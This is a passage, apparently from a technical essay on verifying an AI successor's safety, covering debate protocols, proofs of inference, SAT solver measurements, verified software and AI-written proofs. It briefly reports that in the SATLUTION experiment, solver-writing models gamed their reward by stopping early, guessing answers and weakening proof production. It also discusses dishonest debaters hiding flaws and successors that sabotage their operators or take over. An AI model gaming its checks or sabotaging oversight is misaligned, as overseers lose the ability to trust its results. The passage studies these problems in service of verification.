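All these protocols translate the computation into polynomials, so they need an exact definition of it. Nobody has such a definition of human judgment. Complexity theorists model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for computations that may consult an arbitrary oracle.

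Adding a competing prover makes efficient checking possible again. In AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a weaker judge. Suppose system A claims that a billion-step review of a plan that includes human judgments ended in approval. A can state where the review stood halfway through, and system B can choose the half it thinks contains a mistake. After about 30 rounds of halving, one step is left, and a person judges it.

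The original theory allowed both debaters unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs little more time than the review itself takes, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a review with T steps and memory S, the debaters need time proportional to T log T, the verifier needs time proportional to S log T, and the number of human judgments is constant. They also extend the approach to judges whose answers vary randomly, and Lean has checked the main theorem for that case.

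The debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could confirm step by step with careful analysis, and to predict the human judgments it relies on. If a parent has good grounds for trusting its successor but can't break them into steps that people can judge, the protocol does not help. Training must also produce a debater that actually argues for the correct side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that most guarantees ignore the mistakes people make when checking.

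### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Letting the debaters expand only the disputed parts of an argument would take less computation, but it allows a dishonest debater to hide a flaw. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes and A claims that x is prime. A splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. B can use a fast primality test to determine that A is wrong, but can't find an interval that contains a factor without factoring x, which is believed to be infeasible. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with debate.

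*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced prover–estimator debate, which requires less of B. A, the prover, splits its claim into q subclaims, and B, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. A then picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A earns a reward only if it correctly identifies an error in B's probabilities. In the factoring example, B can give each interval a 1/q probability of being the false one. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't gain by challenging these probabilities.

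The main theorem shows that B can keep any prover's expected reward close to what its correct answers earn, using not much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can count on a reward only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if assigning each subclaim a probability of at most ε of being wrong means assigning the conclusion a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do is 4-stable. The first version of the theorem was incorrect because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now coauthors.

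The stability condition is poorly suited to claims that a successor never does something. Such a claim is true only if every subclaim is true, which makes ρ equal to q. To tell an honest prover from a dishonest one after d rounds of splitting, B has to keep its errors below 1/ρ^(d+1), and the theorem's bound on B's work grows with the square of ρ^(d+1). When ρ = q, that is more than the square of the number of basic steps in the argument, so the bound exceeds the work of checking every step. The bound saves work only if ρ is below about √q. For ρ = 4, this requires more than 16 subclaims per split, which pushes another factor in the bound, 2^(3q), above 10¹⁴. Trained debaters might do much better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

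The theorem's guarantee is also an average over questions drawn from some distribution, so a debater could satisfy it and still be wrong on the rare question that decides whether a dangerous successor takes over.

### Checking human judgments with one prover

Debate assumes that the two systems are about equally capable and that one of them tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask when a single prover is enough. One prover isn't enough when the result depends on every one of a million unpredictable human answers, because the verifier then has to check them all.

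Efficient protocols exist for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. This robustness lets the verifier spot-check the answers the prover supplies. If more than 1% are false, 500 random checks find at least one false answer with probability above 99%. The difficult part is stopping the prover from changing its answers when later questions depend on earlier ones, so the protocols make it commit to its answers at the start. If the prover has limited computing power, the number of human judgments needed is proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many the computation used.

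Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgment should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. That is reasonable for an overall assessment of quality, but not for a review that asks a million times whether an act is acceptable and approves the successor only if every answer is yes. One changed answer can change the result of such a review, so ε must be below one in a million, and the verifier again needs about a million judgments. Debate can handle this case with few judgments if the opponent can find the unacceptable act and point to it.

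### Models that prove their answers

A verifier can require a successor to supply a proof with each answer, instead of proving in advance that the answers will be correct. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum call a model that supplies such proofs "self-proving". For example, a model that reports 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 can add the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 21, so none can be larger.

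As Chen and colleagues describe these models, soundness has its usual strong form, so the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the model does. Completeness is weaker, because the model only has to succeed on most inputs from some distribution. Bad training can therefore stop a model from producing proofs, but it doesn't weaken soundness. The approach covers only questions that already have an interactive proof, and nobody has written one for whether a power grid plan is good.

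### Cryptographic proofs of inference

After a checker accepts a safety proof for a particular set of weights, someone still has to verify that the deployed successor's outputs come from those weights. A cryptographic proof of inference can show this. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that fixes them, and attaches to each output a proof that a network with those weights computed it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using such proofs to detect secretly substituted models and to help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

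Proving time has fallen quickly. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token, partly because of faster hardware. Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

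| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters | 400 billion, about 16 billion of them active per token | 32.5 billion |
| Longest context | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| Cost relative to inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
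| Hides the weights | yes | no |

Sable's lower overhead is measured against its own software for running the model. Compared with a standard fast system, the overhead is a factor of about 90. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public prices.

Sable uses the sumcheck protocol, with a prime of about 2³¹ and random choices from a larger number system with about 2¹²⁴ elements. A false claim passes with probability about 2⁻¹⁰³. The protocol needs exact arithmetic, but ordinary inference rounds its numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and the order of operations. Sable therefore replaces the network with an integer-only version, whose most likely next token matches the original's in 86.3% of positions. A safety proof about the original network would not automatically apply to this version, so the parent should write its proof about the version that will run.

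The checker also has to be correct. Lean has checked FlashProve's protocol and a slow reference verifier, and the fast C++ verifier agreed with the reference on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The scope of a proof matters too. Solberg points out that by default a FlashProve proof covers one token, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices that produced it.

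Weaker guarantees take far less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the operator commit to all the intermediate values of a run and reveal only those along a few random paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce its proof. A cheating operator may escape detection on a single query but is likely to be caught over many. Other researchers are extending cryptographic proofs to training, so that a developer could show where a set of weights came from. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the measured proving work for a 512-token challenge took 16 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, not counting the commitment to the weights.

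None of these proofs shows that an output is safe. If a successor has learned to sabotage its operators, a proof of inference shows only that its outputs came from the approved weights. A prover could also prove the result of a safety test, for instance that a fixed program ran the successor on a million test cases and found no violations. People would then not have to trust whoever ran the tests, but the proof would not cover untested cases.

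## Measurements of SAT and SMT solvers on growing problems

Worst-case theorems do not determine how long a proof search takes on the formulas that engineers write. SAT solvers have the longest record of measurements because researchers have held competitions between them since 1992.

### Conflict-driven clause learning on eight clauses

Nearly all leading SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of a variable and then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal must be true, which may force further values in other clauses. If this step, called unit propagation, makes every literal of some clause false, the solver traces the conflict back to the guesses that caused it, records the reason as a new clause and undoes one or more guesses.

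Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, give an example of a small unsatisfiable formula:

| No. | Clause | No. | Clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a or b or not c | 5 | a or c or d |
| 2 | not a or not b or c | 6 | not a or not c or not d |
| 3 | b or c or not d | 7 | not a or b or d |
| 4 | not b or not c or d | 8 | a or not b or not d |

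A CDCL solver could refute it like this, with the forcing clause in brackets after each forced value:

| Guesses in force | Forced values | Clause that fails | New clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a true, b true | c true (2), d false (6) | 4 | 9: not a or not b |
| a true | b false (9), d true (7), c true (3) | 6 | 10: not a |
| b true | a false (10), d false (8), c true (5) | 4 | 11: not b |
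| none | a false (10), b false (11), c false (1), d true (5) | 3 | empty clause |

In the first row, clause 4 fails because d is false. Clause 6 forced that value, so the solver resolves clauses 4 and 6 on d and gets "not a or not b or not c". Clause 2 forced c to be true, so resolving on c gives "not a or not b". Only b now has a value that dates from the latest guess, so the solver stops resolving and records the clause. It then undoes the guess about b, and clause 9 forces the opposite value. The whole run amounts to 12 resolution steps.

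Solvers for large formulas also restart often while keeping some of what they have learned, delete clauses that seem useless, and favor variables from recent conflicts when guessing values.

### What CDCL inherits from resolution

Because CDCL's refutations are resolution refutations, Haken's lower bound for the pigeonhole formulas also applies to its running time.

Conversely, Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche showed around 2010 that CDCL can match any resolution refutation with at most polynomial overhead if it restarts often enough, keeps every clause it learns and always makes the best possible guess. Real solvers, however, delete many learned clauses to save memory. And if P ≠ NP, the Atserias–Müller theorem rules out any efficient guessing method that always keeps the overhead polynomial.

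Atserias's *Algorithmic Complexity of Certified Unsatisfiability* describes a weaker guarantee for random guesses. If a formula with n variables and three literals per clause has a refutation of polynomial length, then CDCL with enough restarts, enough random guesses and unlimited memory finds a refutation in about exp(√n (log n)^1.5) steps. For 10,000 variables, with the unknown constants set to 1, that is about 10^1,214 steps. This is far fewer than the 10^3,010 possible assignments, but still too many to explain why solvers finish in practice.

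In the proceedings of the *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*, Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh prove that a fully specified version of CDCL takes polynomial time on formulas expressing that every finite ordering has a least element. Their theorem does not assume that the solver always guesses ideally. Plain backtracking search, which learns no clauses, takes exponential time on the same formulas.

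Solvers can also avoid resolution's limits by adding other kinds of reasoning. Beame and Sun, in the same proceedings, extend CDCL so that it learns disjunctions of parity equations. In tests on Tseitin formulas, which encode contradictory parity conditions on a graph and can be exponentially hard for resolution, their prototype's running time appeared to grow almost polynomially. But the prototype produces refutations in resolution over parities, so Braun's exponential lower bound applies to it.

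### Running time as problems grow

Schur numbers give a family of formulas that grows regularly. S(k) is the largest n for which one can color the numbers 1 to n with k colors so that no solution of a + b = c has all three numbers in the same color. To show that S(k) is at most n, a solver must refute a formula about the numbers 1 to n + 1, with one variable for each pair of a number and a color.

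| Colors | S(k) | Variables in the formula to refute | How people settled it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 13 | 42 | by hand |
| 4 | 44 | 180 | by computer, by 1965 |
| 5 | 160 | 805 | more than 14 CPU years, in 2017 |
| 6 | at least 536 | at least 3,222 | still open in 2017 |

*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) reports that finding a valid five-coloring of the numbers 1 to 160 takes less than a minute. A coloring is valid if a, b and a + b never all have the same color, and about 2.4 billion valid colorings exist. Adding the number 161 adds only five variables but leaves no valid coloring, and proving that took 14 CPU years (years of work for one processor).

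The pigeonhole formulas become infeasible at even smaller sizes, usually a little above ten holes for a CDCL solver with no special preprocessing, when the formula has fewer than 300 variables. Random formulas with three literals per clause are hardest near 4.27 clauses per variable, where they switch from almost certainly satisfiable to almost certainly unsatisfiable. Zongxu Mu and Holger Hoos measured solvers at this ratio in 2015. The median running time grew exponentially with the number of variables for three solvers that can prove unsatisfiability, and polynomially on satisfiable formulas for three that can only search for satisfying assignments.

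Multiplier circuits are another hard case. Solvers given only clauses fail to prove that two differently built multipliers always produce the same output, even at sizes well below the 64 bits of an ordinary processor. Engineers can verify larger multipliers by representing the circuits as polynomials and using computer algebra.

Formulas from hardware and software verification can have millions of variables, and solvers often settle them in minutes. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that some formulas were so large that programs ran out of memory just reading them. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty. A parent AI that knows only that its successor's safety formula has 10 million variables can't tell whether the proof will take a minute or a century.

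### Why large formulas can be easy

Researchers have proposed several kinds of structure that might make large formulas easy to solve. One is low treewidth, which means roughly that the variables fall into small overlapping groups arranged like a tree. If no group has more than w + 1 variables, an algorithm can process the groups one at a time, in about 2^w steps each.

In Atserias's formula about a machine with three states, the variables for each moment share clauses only with those for the next, so the treewidth stays the same however long the input is. The formula has about four million variables for an input of a million symbols, but a program can solve it in one pass by keeping a list of the states the machine could be in. So a successor that runs for longer need not be harder to verify if it carries little information from one step to the next.

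Formulas with low treewidth are always easy to solve, but formulas with high treewidth can be easy too. De Colnet, Laarman and Lee, in Ignatiev and Szeider's proceedings, study random formulas with two literals per clause. The treewidth of these formulas grows in proportion to the number of variables once they have more than half as many clauses as variables, yet a standard algorithm decides any formula with two literals per clause in linear time.

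Another proposal is small backdoor sets, which Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced in 2003. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned values, let simple steps like unit propagation settle the rest. A circuit's inputs always form a backdoor, because their values determine every gate. But a solver may have to check up to 2^b cases for a backdoor of b variables, so one with 20 variables is useful and one with 1,000 inputs is not. The solver also has to find a small backdoor, which can be hard.

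Community structure has the weakest theoretical support of these explanations. A formula has it if its variables form clusters, with many clauses inside each cluster and few between them. Industrial formulas often have this structure, and experiments have found that it correlates with CDCL's speed. But in 2016 Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia proved that some random formulas with strong clusters still need exponentially long resolution refutations. Clustering does not guarantee a short refutation because a single cluster can contain a hard formula.

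Structure matters a great deal, but none of these measures reliably predicts how long a solver will take. For a hard problem, sampling can work better. Before the main computation, Heule split the problem for five colors into millions of subproblems and solved a random selection. The results implied a total of many decades of CPU time, so Heule looked for and found a better way to split the formula. A parent could use sampling to estimate how much computation its own proof would take before starting it. The estimate would apply only to one method of splitting, and it could be far too low if the sample missed a few extremely hard subproblems.

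### Proofs measured in terabytes

Heule's method, cube-and-conquer, combines two kinds of search. A look-ahead solver tries both values of many variables, picks the variables that simplify the formula most, and uses them to split the formula into cases called cubes. CDCL solvers then handle the cubes independently, on as many processors as are available. The complete proof must show that every change to the original formula was legitimate, that the cubes cover all possibilities, and that each cube is impossible.

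For the problem about a² + b² = c², Heule and colleagues started from 7,825 numbers, but after simplification the formula had only 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. They split it into a million cubes, and then into billions of smaller ones. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) gives the checking time for their proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how another team regenerated the proof and checked it with a formally verified program.

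| Problem | Solving | Proof size | Checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythagorean triples | about 2 days on 800 cores | almost 200 TB | about 4 CPU years |
| Pythagorean triples, second run | 508 CPU days | 389 TB | 2,608 CPU days, plus 871 to convert the proof |
| Schur number five | over 14 CPU years | over 2,000 TB | about 36 CPU years |

The verified checker in the second run never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, although the proof it checked was almost six million times as large. It handled the cubes one at a time and read each proof piece by piece. However, checking took about five times as long as solving, and about 2.6 times as long for Schur number five. It is therefore realistic to check an enormous proof with little memory, but the recipient may need as much computing power as the prover.

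Storing the whole proof is not always necessary. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct their 200-terabyte proof.

The same approach has settled geometric questions. In 2019 Joshua Brakensiek, Heule, John Mackey and David Narváez used it to resolve the last open case of Keller's conjecture, showing that whenever unit cubes fill seven-dimensional space, two of them share a complete face. In *Happy Ending* (2024), Heule and Scheucher proved that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Their method of splitting the problem sped up the solving in proportion to the number of cores, even with thousands of them.

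However small the checker is, people must also trust the encoding of the question as a formula. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) calls the correctness of its encoding impossible to guarantee formally. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024) reduces the risk of error with a Lean proof that connects the hexagon formula to a statement about points in the plane. People then only have to judge whether a short geometric statement matches what they mean, instead of inspecting the program that generated the clauses. The same method would work for a successor whose specification is short enough for people to read.

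### Certificate formats and their checkers

The simplest certificate lists every resolution step, but such lists get very long, so solvers usually write down only the clauses they learn. To check "not a or not b" in the example above, a checker assumes that a and b are both true and applies unit propagation. Clause 2 forces c to be true, clause 6 forces d to be false, and clause 4 fails, so the new clause must follow. A clause that passes this test has the reverse unit propagation (RUP) property.

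DRAT, the standard format, also lets a proof delete clauses it no longer needs, which speeds up checking. The proof can add some clauses that do not follow from the formula, such as definitions of new variables, provided that a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable. Heule and colleagues note that DRAT proofs are as powerful as extended resolution, up to polynomial differences in length. Cook's short proof of the pigeonhole principle can therefore be written in DRAT, and the difficulty is getting a solver to find it.

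Solvers are making some progress here. Pollitt and colleagues, in Ignatiev and Szeider's proceedings, changed the solver CaDiCaL to introduce names for patterns that recur in its learned clauses. The modified solver was substantially faster on several families of hard combinatorial problems and no slower on the competition's formulas. In the same proceedings, Anders, Codel and Heule describe a preprocessing tool that exploits symmetries, such as the interchangeable colors in Schur's problem. The tool improved CaDiCaL's score on the 2025 competition's formulas by 22%.

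A DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that propagate. An LRAT certificate lists them, so for the step above it would include the hint "2, 6, 4". The checker then only has to look up three clauses, so it runs faster and is easier to prove correct. A verified checker has been proved, in a proof assistant, to accept a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable.

SAT Competition's *Output Format* lists three verified tools that entrants can choose from. cake_lpr checks LRAT and a more powerful related format, and GRAT uses its own format. The third option, VeriPB with the verified checker CakePB, uses linear inequalities such as x + y + z ≥ 2, which suit problems that involve counting. In 2025 the competition allowed 5,000 seconds for solving and 45,000 for checking, and a problem counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Codel and colleagues report that checking usually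 took about as long as solving, but much less time with LRAT. Some large proofs exceeded the available memory.

People have also verified entire solvers, but a checker is much smaller and doesn't change when developers rewrite the solver each year.

Certificates are harder to produce when many processors share learned clauses, because a single proof file becomes a bottleneck. Götz, Dörr and Schreiber designed a format in which every processor writes its own file and the checkers also work in parallel, and tested it on up to 3,072 cores. Another approach checks each step as the solver makes it, without storing a proof. In the 2026 competition, a variant that did this performed much worse than the same group's main entry, but it also used a different underlying solver, so the difference overstates how much checking reduces performance.

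### More processors

The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of what extra hardware can achieve. These are the best results from SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), in which a German research group reports on its own and others' entries:

| Cores | Time limit per problem | Maximum core-seconds | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

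With 32 times as much computing, the largest system solved 9% more problems than the single-core winner. Its time limit per problem was 25 times shorter, so its main benefit was speed. The comparison isn't exact, because the entries used different software, but it fits exponential growth. If each additional variable multiplies the work by a constant, 32 times as much computing adds only a fixed number of variables to the problems a solver can handle.

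### Quantifiers and multiplication

Many properties of programs are awkward to express in clauses, so verification tools often use SMT solvers. Inside an SMT solver, a CDCL solver guesses which basic statements are true. It might guess that x > 3, x < y and y < 2 all hold. A separate procedure for arithmetic finds that these three contradict each other, and the CDCL solver learns a clause that excludes the combination.

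SMT solvers handle linear arithmetic well. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFLIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), which covers formulas with linear integer arithmetic and no quantifiers, the best solver settled 286 of 300 problems within 20 minutes each. Multiplying variables together makes the task much harder. Yuri Matiyasevich's work showed in 1970 that no algorithm can decide every such formula over the integers. In SMT-COMP's *QF_UFNIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), which allows this multiplication, the best solver settled 264 of 339 problems.

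Quantifiers cause a different difficulty, because a solver given a statement that begins "for every x" has to choose which values of x to substitute, and there may be infinitely many. SMT-COMP's *UFNIA (Single Query Track)* (2025) reports that the best solver settled 3,772 of 6,313 problems (60%) whose formulas contain both quantifiers and multiplication. This rate and the earlier 95% and 78% come from different sets of problems, so they don't measure exactly how much harder each feature makes a problem.

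A somewhat longer time limit would probably not help much. In the last group, the best solver averaged 54 seconds on the problems it solved, but it timed out after 20 minutes on 2,537 others. Parallel hardware doesn't remove the difficulty either. In SMT-COMP's *QF_NIA (Parallel Track)* (2025), the winner used about 60 cores and solved 21 of 44 nonlinear problems.

### Solvers that language models rewrite

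Experts disagree about how much human developers have improved solvers. Karem Sakallah said in 2023 that there had been no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades. In a 2024 talk, Armin Biere replied with results from running 25 past competition winners on the same hardware, and concluded that solvers keep getting faster.

AutoSAT, a system from Sun and colleagues, uses language models to rewrite a solver's heuristics. The rewritten solvers beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems, and the much stronger solver Kissat on four.

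Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let models change a whole solver. Their system, SATLUTION, began with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 rounds, one Claude model planned changes, another wrote the code, and the system measured the result on the 400 problems from 2024. On the 2025 problems, which the system had not used in these rounds, the best three versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of 400. On the same hardware, the human-written winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331.

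A lead of 13 problems is large for this competition, but 53 problems remained unsolved. It is also unclear how much of the gain would help a parent that needs proofs of safety, which come from unsatisfiable formulas. The models concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas while the system rewarded the number of problems solved. After Yu and colleagues added a score that also rewards speed, the models shifted their effort to satisfiable ones.

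The 2026 SAT Competition set up separate categories for solvers that AI systems wrote or tuned. These solvers are ineligible for the regular prizes under the competition's *Competition Tracks*, but they must provide the same certificates as other solvers.

Models can also help find examples. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) concerns a variant of Schur's problem in which the two numbers being added must differ. FunSearch, in which a language model writes search programs, divided the numbers 1 to 195 into five valid classes. A SAT search that fixed part of the structure in advance reached 207, and the certificate is five lists of numbers.

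In SATLUTION, a new solver version could earn a reward only after an independent program had checked its certificates (satisfying assignments and DRAT proofs) on test formulas. Four versions failed these or other correctness tests, and 11 crashed on some problems. In an earlier trial without the researchers' written rules, models tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable, and some of their edits weakened proof production. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a solver will be right on the next formula, but a user who checks the certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer doesn't need that guarantee.

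## The cost of verified software and of machine-written proofs

SAT and SMT solvers run without human help, but they cannot prove a whole operating system correct on their own. People wrote the proofs for the best-known verified programs themselves, using proof assistants, and the records of those projects show how much work this takes.

### A kernel and a compiler

The kernel of an operating system controls which programs can use the processor, the memory and the devices. In 2009 a team in Australia finished an Isabelle proof that the C code of a small kernel, seL4, always follows a separate, more abstract specification. The proof covers every situation the kernel can be in, so it rules out crashes and unsafe operations along with much else. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives these figures:

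| Part of the project | Size |
| --- | --- |
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Assembly code | 600 lines |
| C code that the proof covers | 7,500 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| All work, including design and new tools | about 25 person-years |

The proof is about 27 times as long as the code it covers. The engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, according to the team's retrospective, cited in *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026).

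The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct, and it did not cover the code that starts the machine. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes later proofs that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules. These proofs still assume that the processor behaves as its manual specifies, so they don't apply to a machine whose chip behaves differently.

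The other example in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, 2016), alongside seL4, is CompCert, a C compiler. Its main theorem is that the machine code it produces does only what the C program permits. Xavier Leroy, who led the project, reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, roughly three-quarters of them proof.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs and reported in 2011 that they had found cases of wrong code from every compiler except the then-current version of CompCert, which they tested for about six CPU-years. Earlier versions of CompCert had errors in parts that the proof didn't cover. One came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that no PowerPC has. The assembler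 rejected them, so nobody ran the faulty code, but the compiler's proof could not have revealed the problem.

### How proofs grow with their statements

To estimate how much work it takes to verify a larger system, a parent needs a measure of how proof length grows with the size of the statement being proved. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) measured 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software verification projects in a public archive of Isabelle proofs. It defined a statement's size as the number of definitions the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions, and found that proof length grew roughly with the square of that number.

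The blog post *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) calls this quadratic growth highly intuitive. Proving that a piece of code preserves an invariant requires considering all the state that can affect the code. If a system has 20 operations and 20 invariants, and every operation must preserve every invariant, it needs 400 proofs. Doubling both numbers raises the total to 1,600. The post also warns against comparing projects by their ratio of proof to code, because under quadratic growth the ratio rises with size. seL4's ratio of 27 lines of proof per line of C therefore does not generalize to systems of other sizes.

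If the same curve held for whole systems, a specification ten times the size of seL4's would need about 20 million lines of proof, or 2,500 person-years at the seL4 team's pace. This extrapolation is loose because the study measured individual lemmas, all from systems that people chose expecting to be able to verify them.

Still, quadratic growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the lower bounds for resolution, and good design can shorten the proofs. If a system of size n consists of k equal parts that can't interfere with each other, the parts need about k(n/k)² = n²/k lines of proof in total, so dividing the system into ten isolated parts cuts the total by a factor of ten. A kernel like seL4 can provide this isolation. A parent could put a successor's components in separate compartments and rely on one proof about the kernel to show that they can't interfere, but the parent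 would still have to prove that the permitted communication between them is safe.

### What automatic tools prove in 15 minutes

Automatic verifiers need no human guidance, but they usually prove much narrower properties. The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares them every year. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which tested 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. In each task, a verifier checks one of six properties, such as whether a program can reach a forbidden function, misuse memory, or run forever. The limit per task is 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory.

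A correct proof earns two points and a correctly found violation earns one. Declaring a faulty program safe costs 32 points. The results page of SV-COMP (2026) includes these categories:

| Programs and property | Tasks | Best score, as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small test programs, memory safety | 3,271 | 100% |
| Programs with loops, forbidden function | 764 | 74% |
| Programs with arrays, forbidden function | 427 | 65% |
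| Floating-point programs, forbidden function | 1,400 | 43% |
| Hardware designs translated into C, forbidden function | 1,224 | 23% |

The tools do best on simple programs with a standard kind of error. None of the six properties comes close to "this kernel always follows its specification".

A verifier that declares a program safe should supply a witness, such as a set of loop invariants, that a second program can check. But Beyer and Strejček report that the competition has no supported format for such witnesses in several categories, including memory safety, arrays and floating-point numbers. The organizers can still score those answers because they know the right ones in advance, but nobody would know the right answer about a new successor.

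### Hundreds of results in one release

AI has reduced the work of finding proofs more than any earlier tool. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that an internal model wrote on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate.

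OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and failed on more than nine-tenths. If failures used as much computing as successes, including them raises the cost per result about elevenfold, to between $1,000 and $11,000.

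Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. None of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. The web page *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Translating a known proof into Lean has also become much faster. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had led a community effort to do the same since 2024, on a five-year grant.

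The seL4 project produced about 8,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 13 million lines would take more than 1,600 person-years. But a line of machine-written proof may accomplish far less than a human-written line, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon showed.

### The same theorems at two lengths

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its size as 175,187 Lean files and about 17 million lines. Five days later, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines.

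The first proof is about 224 times as long as the second. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the short version has 113,000 lines including comments and blank lines, which lowers the ratio to about 150. A more readable edition has around 300,000 lines of code.

Sernau's team shortened the proof by rewriting it. Very little of the excess was unused material. Before Sernau's version appeared, volunteers had tried to delete everything that the final theorems don't depend on. Jay reports that this would have removed at most 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the mathematical tools for it, many of which Lean's library lacked.

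Repetition plausibly accounts for much of the length, since AI systems use lemmas less than people do. A lemma shortens a proof if several later steps use it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, achieves 73% of the available shortening, while other research code by people achieves 61%. OpenAI's proofs achieve a smaller share than Mathlib's. *Lean Census* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, where 30% of theorems have a smaller claim proved inside their own proof, where other proofs can't reuse it, compared with 10% in Mathlib. A proof that never reuses anything resembles tree-like resolution.

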